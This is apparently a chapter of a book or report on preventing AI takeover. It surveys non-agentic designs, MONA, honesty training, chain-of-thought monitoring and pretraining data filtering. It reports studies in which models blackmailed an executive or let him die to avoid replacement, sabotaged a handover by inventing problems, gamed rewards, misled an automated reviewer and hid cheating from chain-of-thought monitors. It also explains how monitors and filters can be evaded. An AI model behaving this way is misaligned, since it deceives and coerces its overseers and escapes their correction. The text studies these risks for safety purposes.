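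Scientist AI removes one condition for deception, the aim that a false belief would serve. It keeps the model of the audience, since a good predictor of human affairs has to understand liars and their victims. The design gives up the ability to act, and its methods are unproven. An outside review, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), places it among approaches that depart significantly from the standard way of building leading models. In the long-term plan, developers would train the system from scratch. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that researchers had tried the key inference methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than frontier models. The 2026 paper specifies what the software that sorts claims from facts must do, but does not provide a finished algorithm.

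### Restricting agents instead of replacing them

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would allow some agents, but considers AI dangerous when it combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments forbid systems that combine all three at levels matching or exceeding top human ability. Systems with only one of these properties are relatively easy to manage. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives the examples of an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program (highly capable but narrow). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but need much more care.

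This rule is meant to keep planning and persistence out of any system clever and broad enough to use them for a takeover, rather than to remove any single condition from all systems. Where a permitted system acts autonomously, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits its scope, consisting of a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already provide such probabilities in other safety-critical fields. He hopes for mathematical proofs that, for example, a person can always shut the system down, but concedes that engineers can currently give such proofs only for short programs and simple properties.

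Aguirre acknowledges that it would "take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases". He thinks people could still get most of the benefits from tools, and that waiting is less harmful than an irreversible mistake. The restriction would be difficult to apply in practice because all three properties come in degrees. The leading models of late 2026 are already broad and capable, and agents based on them work with less and less supervision, so regulators would have to allow some existing products and prohibit others.

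A narrower restriction changes how agents learn. Reinforcement learning often leads to *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. A hack that takes several steps is especially hard to catch, because each step may look innocent. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind address this in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

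Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for everything good that follows from it:

credit for step t = r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t. If an odd early move makes a large reward possible ten steps later, training strengthens the odd move. MONA cuts off the later terms and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

credit for step t = r(t) + a(t)

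The approval a(t) reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be in the long run. The model learns to take steps the overseer considers promising, and is not rewarded when a strategy succeeds later for reasons the overseer did not foresee. In a blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the aim is agents whose long-term plans follow strategies humans can predict.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a model writes tests for a piece of software and then writes the software to pass them. Ordinary training can teach it to write easy tests, because software that passes them is easier to write. In the second, an agent in a grid world pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera stops the agent after that, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in more. The third involves loan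 applications. Farquhar and colleagues report that MONA prevented multi-step hacks that ordinary training produced, without giving the overseers extra information. The settings are small and artificial, but the result matters because MONA worked even though the overseers could not detect the hacks.

MONA removes the reward for long plans that people do not understand, including plans to hide something for later gain. It also discourages good plans that people do not understand. AlphaGo won games with moves that experts at first took for mistakes, and an overseer scoring each move might have trained it not to play them.

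Developers are also tempted to undo the method, because an overseer who waits to see how a step turned out will give better-informed approval. Waiting, however, lets the later rewards back into a(t). *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up on the grid world, takes up this problem, which the original researchers had left open. The more the approval depends on outcomes, the weaker the protection may become, and in the limit the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

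### Designing a drug with and without an agent

Suppose a company wants a molecule that slows the growth of a certain tumour. It could give the job to an agent with a budget and accounts at several outside laboratories. The agent would read the literature, design candidates, order tests and study the results, repeating this process for months while staff check in once a week.

To develop a molecule well, an AI agent needs a goal that lasts for months, memory, money and the ability to write to people. If its training rewarded good test results, it could order tests likely to make its molecule look good, or leave a worrying result out of the weekly report. More computing power and a larger budget would also help it, whichever molecule it was developing.

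With a system like Scientist AI, the company keeps the goal and the system supplies estimates. Suppose an early compound slows the tumour and two theories could explain why: it blocks enzyme A, or it blocks enzyme B. The system gives each theory a probability of 50% and looks for the most informative experiment. This can be measured by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the theories. Testing the compound at a higher dose gains 0 bits if both theories predict the same result. Testing it on cells that lack enzyme A is better, since the compound should do nothing there if the first theory is right. If this test were perfectly reliable, it would gain 1 bit, enough to identify the right theory. If it gives the right answer 90% of the time, the gain is about 0.53 bits, and one result raises the probability of the theory it supports from 50% to 90%.

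The chemists decide whether to run the experiment, add the result to the data and ask again. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a separate component could learn to propose informative experiments, and Scientist AI could also screen out dangerous or unethical ones. Drexler's version of the project would divide the work among specialized AI systems. One would propose molecules, another would predict their toxicity and a third would plan how to make them, and none would need unrelated skills such as writing emails.

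Waiting for human approval slows a project, but how much depends on the work. If each laboratory test takes seven days and the chemists take one more to approve the next, the project takes about 14% longer than it would with an agent, which may be acceptable. In a project that consists of millions of quick computer simulations, approving each one by hand would be impractical, and the company would have to let software choose within limits set in advance.

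### Whether agents would displace tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the best-known case against relying on such systems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Part of his argument is that companies that let their systems act will beat those that don't. With a tool, a person has to read the advice and act on it, and in share trading or network defence the opportunity is gone by then.

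The other part concerns intelligence itself. A system that chooses which data to study, which experiment to run or which line of thought to continue will learn more from the same resources than one that only takes in what people supply. These choices are all actions, and developers can train a system to get better at them. On this view, developers who try to build the best possible tool will end up building an agent.

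Drexler disputes the economic part. He argues that human oversight often adds value by keeping the product close to what the customer wants, and that competition gives firms little reason to hand over strategic decisions, which are few and important. People can also guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loops without slowing them down. The drug example supports his argument where physical work sets the pace, but not in network defence, where individual decisions are small but must be made very fast.

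Scientist AI is a partial answer to the point about intelligence. Some of its components make choices. One proposes intermediate statements that might help answer a question, much as a mathematician sketches a proof, and another proposes experiments. But in training, the system scores the statements by how well they help explain fixed data, and the experiments by simulated information gain. Choosing what to think about does not require a preference about how the world turns out. A non-agentic system can therefore have most of the benefit Gwern describes if it comes from choices of this kind, but not if it comes from trying things in the real world and learning from the consequences, because consequence-invariant training forbids that.

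Bengio and his co-authors accept that tools may not be enough. They suggest that humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it against a rogue one, and propose using Scientist AI to find out whether such an agent is possible. Aguirre accepts that companies and nations are racing towards autonomous systems, and wants laws to change their incentives by capping computing power and imposing strict liability on developers who combine the three properties.

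### Tools in a loop

A tool can also become an agent after it leaves the laboratory. A user could ask a Scientist AI what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer automatically, feed the result into the next question and repeat. A fairly short program could run this loop, supplying the goal, the memory and the access to the world, while the Scientist AI supplied the intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this loop and states that someone might build it by accident.

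The loop is troubling because instrumental convergence can shape a plan even when the Predictor that produces it has no goals of its own. Suppose a user asks which plan is most likely to make a company the market leader. If taking over rivals' computers would improve the odds, an honest answer will include it. The 2025 proposal concedes that asking for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals.

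Its main defence is a guardrail, in which another instance of Scientist AI estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the surrounding software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* gives a hypothetical example in which an agentic scaffold proposes deploying a software patch and the Predictor, acting as supervisor, forecasts the likely consequences. Because people's instructions are ambiguous, the guardrail should reject any action that would break a safety rule under any plausible reading of that rule. It also has to be at least as capable as the system it guards, or that system might find a way past it.

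A guardrail protects against careless users and well-meaning companies, but not against a thief who copies the weights and runs the model without it. The 2025 proposal states that technical measures cannot deal with such cases without laws, security and treaties. The formal argument of 2026 also does not cover the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Drexler's specialists have the same problem because, as he points out, people can assemble a risky system from safe components. These designs can make agency something people add deliberately, in code that others can read, whereas under current methods it may emerge from training unnoticed. Aguirre's rule addresses the loop more directly by banning any general and highly intelligent tool that someone has made autonomous, though enforcing the ban would still require finding out who had built one.

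### Goals that emerge from prediction

Training for prediction might produce goals that nobody intended. Most familiarly, a system could pick up goals by imitating people, and separating "someone wrote this" from "this is true" is meant to prevent that. If training rewards long-run accuracy, the system could also improve its score in a subtler way, by making the world easier to predict, for instance by nudging its users into routines. Consequence-invariant training removes that incentive because the data are fixed before training begins, so nothing the Predictor does to the world can change its score.

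That leaves bad luck. Training might happen to produce a Predictor with a hidden goal that it pursues through slightly distorted answers. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group all possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

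Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a harmful plan would have to get past the guardrail many times. Suppose it depended on 20 safety questions, and a Predictor had a one in ten chance of wrongly answering "harmless" to each. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 20 wrong would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a hidden goal would be a shared cause of all 20 errors, so the argument depends mainly on C. They reply that training gives no signal favouring dangerous Predictors and could favour them only by accident. That is plausible, but a system that has learned to model schemers in detail already has many of the abilities it would need to scheme, and nobody knows how often training would lead it to use them.

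The design offers some protection against hidden goals. The component that proposes intermediate statements writes them in ordinary language, and each statement must improve the prediction. A hidden goal that the system could put into words should therefore show up in its explanations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express this way. According to the 2025 proposal, extra computing power should also make the system safer, because its training objective has a single correct solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. Any real Predictor will fall short of that solution. Once someone has trained a large one, researchers could check whether its remaining errors about harm are scattered or go in the same direction on related questions.

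## Training for honesty and keeping the model's reasoning readable

The leading AI companies sell agents and have been reluctant to replace them with tools that only predict. Instead, they have mainly tried to train agents that are averse to deceiving and threatening people, and to keep the agents' reasoning in text people can read. In Carlsmith's comparison between seizing power and the best alternative, this training should raise I, the system's aversion to the acts a takeover would require. Readable reasoning makes a different condition, lasting concealment, harder to meet, because a system that has to write down its plans will struggle to keep them secret.

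### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", an experiment on whether models would harm the company they worked for to avoid replacement or reach a goal. In the best-known scenario, which Lawfare describes, the instructions gave the model goals that included promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model could learn from a fictional company's emails that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut it down and install a new version. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had tried and failed to talk him out of the shutdown.

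Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die when they faced replacement and their goal conflicted with his plans.

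The experimenters had supplied most of what coercion requires, including the affair, which gave the model leverage, and an email account, which made its threat credible. The test therefore shows what these models tended to do in that position, but little about whether a model could get into it.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real work usually offers other options. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". Critics added that nobody had described a realistic situation in which a model would receive such messages, so it was unclear what the rates predicted.

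One critic rewrote Anthropic's scenario as a routine software change, in which calmer and more professional staff moved one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a rival's model. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but in about half it tried to undermine the change, often by inventing technical problems. The critic then deleted an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten runs of one version without that instruction, Opus 4 showed no sign of trying to preserve itself. However, deleting the instruction from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

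The 96% figure therefore poorly predicts how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone. Anthropic's side replied that it doesn't want a model to blackmail people even in a contrived situation. This standard is reasonable for work on superintelligence because a very capable system would encounter untested situations and could create some of them.

### What later training achieved

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the blackmail to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about badly behaved AI, and treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other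 than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rates. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Added training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations much like the tests, in which the model declines to do harm | 30 million | 15% |
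| The same kind of situations, with the model also reasoning about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped much less than examples that also gave good reasons for it. The advice set worked as well as the largest set of near-copies with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma in those conversations. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

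In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In smaller-scale tests, such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's released models show why the choice of training examples matters. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations unlike those examples, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training and scored 0% on the blackmail tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They also say that a score of 0% on their tests does not guarantee good behavior in other situations, and that aligning superintelligent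 models remains unsolved.

### Training against scheming

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study concealment more directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The paper deals with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Because scheming is hard to measure directly, the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

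Researchers wrote a short set of principles that forbade covert action and strategic deception and told the model to raise conflicts openly. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about these principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

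The researchers also applied the training to a model in which they had planted a hidden goal. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but they still found misbehaviour when they probed further. They could not attribute the whole improvement to honesty, because the models' written reasoning often showed evaluation awareness (recognition that they were being tested), which itself made covert actions rarer.

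### Automated researchers

A developer has to repeat this cycle of diagnosis, training and testing for every failure it knows about, and researchers' time is scarce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to do this work. They chose ten failures, including power seeking, reward hacking and deception. They defined deception as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false.

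For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score on each benchmark (a standard test) was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

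A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so an agent that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged general abilities, and they hid one benchmark from the agents.

The top method for each of the ten failures improved the original model's score on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. On the seven failures they worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas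 after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

Another experiment is closer to the situation developers of superintelligence would face, in which a weaker system helps align a stronger one. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

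Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans. None of the study's reported results came from cheating. The monitor that caught the cheating could read the agents' chains of thought.

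The method works only on failures that somebody can already measure. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents can't work on a failure that is unknown or very rare. A disposition to deceive developers only when a takeover had a real chance of success could be both unknown and very rare. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

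### Honesty or better concealment

Training can penalise only the deception that somebody or something detects. The rate that developers measure is therefore a product:

measured rate = true rate × detection rate

Suppose a model deceives its users in 10% of tasks and graders catch 80% of those cases, so the developers measure a deception rate of 8%. After training, they measure 0.4%. The model may now deceive in only 0.5% of tasks, with graders still catching 80% of cases. Or it may still deceive in 10% of tasks, but in ways the graders catch only 4% of the time. Both models would get nearly the same penalties in training, so the penalties wouldn't favour the more honest one.

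Penalising lies may produce an honest model or one that deceives more carefully, depending partly on what else the training rewards. If a false report of success scores higher than an honest admission of failure, training will favour models that are good at deceiving without being detected. Learning to deceive more carefully brings no benefit when honest reports earn the highest scores. Developers therefore take more of a risk if they only add penalties for lying and leave in place the rewards that made it useful.

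A test can separate honesty from concealment only if honest and concealing models would perform differently on it. In terms of odds:

odds of honesty after a pass = odds before × P(pass if honest) / P(pass if concealing)

Honest and concealing models both pass the test used in training almost every time, so the ratio of their pass rates is close to 1 and a pass is almost no evidence of honesty. Suppose an honest model would pass a new test 95% of the time and a concealing model 38% of the time. Someone who started with even odds should then raise the probability of honesty to about 71% after a pass.

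Tests in situations unlike the training examples are useful because a model that has only learned what its graders look for may not recognise what to hide. Sonnet 4.5 had an excellent blackmail score but did worse than Opus 4.5 on such tests. When experimenters plant a goal in a model, they know what it is hiding and can check whether training removed that goal. Records of ordinary work also help if the model had no reason to think anyone was testing it. Detection methods that have never influenced training are useful too, but passing one becomes weaker evidence once developers use it to choose which model to keep.

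Outside researchers are about to examine some of this evidence at OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question is about the detection rate, which developers rarely know. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential details out of its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the project but complains that it gives the assessors less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

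### Keeping thought in text

One way to raise the detection rate is to read the model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from companies, universities and government, gives two reasons why this can work. The first is that some tasks are too long for a model to do without writing out some of its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a token. Information can get from the upper layers back to the lower ones only through the text. If a model has 100 layers that can each perform one step, it has to write some intermediate results in its chain of thought to work through a plan of 1,000 steps, each depending on the last.

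The second reason is habit. Models learn from human writing and tend to reason in ordinary language even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Habit is weaker protection than need because later training could change it.

Neither reason guarantees that the text contains everything important. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning and do the rest unseen, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score the text for *legibility* (whether a reader can follow it) and *coverage* (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Developers could track these scores across model versions with little effort, but even a clear and complete argument might not be the one that determined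 the answer.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable depends on decisions that developers make long before anyone needs to catch a dangerous plan. One is to keep using designs in which long reasoning has to pass through text. Researchers have built alternatives that carry out more steps internally, as numbers that people cannot read. If half of the 100 layers in the example ran ten times before the model wrote anything, the model could take about 550 steps that don't appear in the text.

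Developers can also keep the chain of thought away from whatever scores the model. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, the score depends on the final answer, so writing down an intention to cheat doesn't lower it. If a grader reads that intention and lowers the score, training will favour both runs in which the model doesn't cheat and runs in which it cheats without saying so. OpenAI researchers tested this kind of penalty in an experiment published in March 2025. With enough training, their model hid its intention and continued to cheat at a significant rate.

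Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too. Raters who have seen the reasoning may also let it influence how they score the answer. Even developers who only use the chain of thought to find and fix flaws in training can, by doing so repeatedly, select for models whose cheating does not show up in it.

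Breaking this rule by rewarding good reasoning steps might produce models that reason more safely, or help people supervise work whose results are hard to judge. Korbak and colleagues say a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of readability for much better alignment. They ask developers to measure readability, publish the results and consider them when choosing a design or deciding which version of a model to release, but they don't ask for a permanent ban.

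### A weaker layer in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at controlling what they wrote while reasoning. This was encouraging because it makes hiding a plan harder.

The outlook for readable reasoning had worsened by September. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that OpenAI used a "looped" transformer for part of GPT-6 Astra, sending information through the same block of layers several times before any text appears. Studies have found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the position paper, said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons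 unrelated to design.

Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also co-wrote the position paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied heavily on chains of thought to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face.

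OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released, says that the model's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the more detailed safety document calls this a "substantial decrease". OpenAI based the finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so it reflects what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

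OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Both claims may be true, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could reflect worse detection rather than better behaviour. Worse detection could explain the whole drop only if the detection rate had fallen by about half. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule out a smaller effect from worse detection.

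OpenAI's later research partly supports both Pachocki and his critics. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) examines how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down and how well it can control what it writes. The more a model can do without writing, the less it needs to think in text, and greater control makes that habit less dependable. Models that had become better at predicting text in pre-training could do more without writing, as could models with some design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control. The researchers consider both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. On this evidence, avoiding looped designs would slow the decline but not stop it.

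Reading the chain of thought can make a monitor worse at detecting violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or the reason the monitor did worse. The institute warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. In other studies, the chain of thought helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. Developers therefore have to test whether the chain of thought helps a particular monitor check a particular model.

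### Routes that a prohibition does not cover

Even if training gives a model a real aversion to lying, a model that plans well will find ways to achieve its goal that the aversion does not quite cover. It might mislead people with true statements, like a seller who truthfully praises a car but doesn't mention its cracked engine. Or it might design another system that has no such aversion. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a stronger form of this objection. He argues that if deceiving people would help a system reach its goal, that is a fact about the world rather than a flaw in the system's thinking. A system that is good at discovering and using helpful facts will tend to rediscover this one, however often training has punished particular examples of deception.

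Carlsmith replies that the strength of this objection depends on how many routes the system has. If it could succeed only by breaking into data centres or lying to particular people, fairly crude aversions to hacking and lying might be enough. Suppose each route has an independent 95% chance of being covered. The chance that all of them are covered is

P(all n routes covered) = 0.95ⁿ

which is about 86% for three routes and 8% for fifty. A planner looking for a gap needs only one.

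Making the aversions as broad as possible would not solve the problem, because a model that refuses anything resembling pressure or secrecy could not negotiate a contract or keep a client's information confidential. The advice experiment gives some reason to think aversions can be both broad and sensible, since examples of a model helping other people with their dilemmas changed how it behaved when it faced its own. But those tests used only a few obvious temptations, and the models were far from superintelligent. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether training can shape motives precisely enough for systems with many routes to power. The number of routes depends on a system's abilities and on what its developers let it know and access.

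## Limiting what a system knows, reaches and can threaten

Developers can also limit what a model could do if training failed to give it the motives they intended. They can keep dangerous subjects out of its training data, restrict the tools and accounts it can use, and keep it away from anything it could use as a threat. Carlsmith calls this "option control." It lowers the chance that an attempt to take power would succeed, and developers can use it without knowing whether the model is honest.

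### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Developers usually train a model to refuse to explain how to make a weapon. The knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who can download the model can train the refusals away, often within a few hundred steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could keep a model from learning the material at all.

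They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms taken from about 24,000 documents on risky biology and flagged any document that contained at least two. More than 90% of documents passed. In the second stage, a small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, classified each flagged document as one to keep or remove. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything flagged, about 8% of the main training set. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

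O'Brien and colleagues used harmless questions on related biology to avoid testing for real weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over 10,000 steps. According to O'Brien, the models' scores improved but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model.

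Other researchers have also found that filtering training data weakens chosen capabilities. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) cut a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by about a third. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

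### How the missing knowledge comes back

The easiest way to restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data is to give the model the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a passage has little need of the model. This is reassuring about misuse, but a system acting on its own could search for the passages itself. Circuit breaking, a later training step that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, made the passages less useful. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood passages combined with further training.

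Further training can also be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The largest model became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but stayed about as good on other proteins. Training it on the missing proteins restored the lost ability and cost at most about $80 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. This may be too low, because they based it on the cost of O'Brien's training runs, which did not fully restore the knowledge, but even ten times as much would not stop a determined group.

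A model can also recover part of a missing skill by getting better at everything else. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without any training signal on how to respond to check. One such model put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check. But when several legal replies were available, the legal reply it ranked highest matched the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. When the researchers restored the missing signal, the chess models learned the skill with less than 8% of the data a new model would have needed. More advanced models needed less data.

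For some skills, Marosi and Antal could predict the effect of an incomplete filter by comparing equally advanced models:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here f is the share of the relevant training that gets through, and the odds are of a correct answer. Suppose a fully trained model has odds of 50 to 1 (98%) and a model with none of the relevant training has even odds. If the filter misses a tenth of the material, the odds are 5.9 to 1, or about 86%. A filter that misses some material can therefore leave most of a skill in place, which is a good reason to remove too much rather than too little.

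The studies conflict on whether larger models relearn more easily. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share. All the models tested were tiny compared with the leading ones.

A very capable system might be able to infer what was filtered out of its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, although no training document stated this. Commenters on O'Brien's work concluded that a model that knows enough chemistry and physics could reconstruct what the filter removed, and that the only way to prevent this would be to weaken its general knowledge or its reasoning. Filtering may therefore delay a superintelligence in acquiring the removed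 knowledge, but it probably won't do so permanently, and the delay will be short if the system can freely read new material and retrain itself.

### Hiding facts about the model itself

To deceive its developers, a system needs to understand its own situation. According to Beren (2023), in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, it would need to know that it is an AI model with goals its developers did not intend, and that they would probably switch it off if they noticed. It would also have to tell tests from real use, know what behaviour the developers hope to see, and understand roughly how they inspect its internal workings. Beren proposes removing machine-learning papers and the main alignment forums from the training data, and guesses that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material with little loss of general ability.

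In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data, from a model's training set. In scenarios where an AI assistant could choose an aligned or a misaligned action, the model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered data. A third model, trained on the unfiltered data plus a small addition (about 1%) of invented documents in which AI systems behaved well, chose the misaligned action 9% of the time.

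The experiment measured which actions the models chose, not whether they could recognise a test, so it doesn't show whether Beren's plan would work. It does suggest that two safety methods conflict, because the documents that improved behaviour most also taught the model about AI systems and the dangerous situations they might face. Anthropic's training on its constitution has the same side effect, since a model that learns what kind of AI system to be will almost certainly also learn that it is an AI system.

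Filtering training data also doesn't remove clues that a model encounters after training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six openly available models and found that all of them distinguished internally between evaluation and deployment. Their developers had not tried to hide information about evaluations from them, so the result doesn't show what a filtered model would do. But a model that reasons well could recognise a test from an implausible company or a secret left where it is bound to look, even if it had never read a paper on AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Deception is a behaviour, and examples of it are common in novels, histories and court records.

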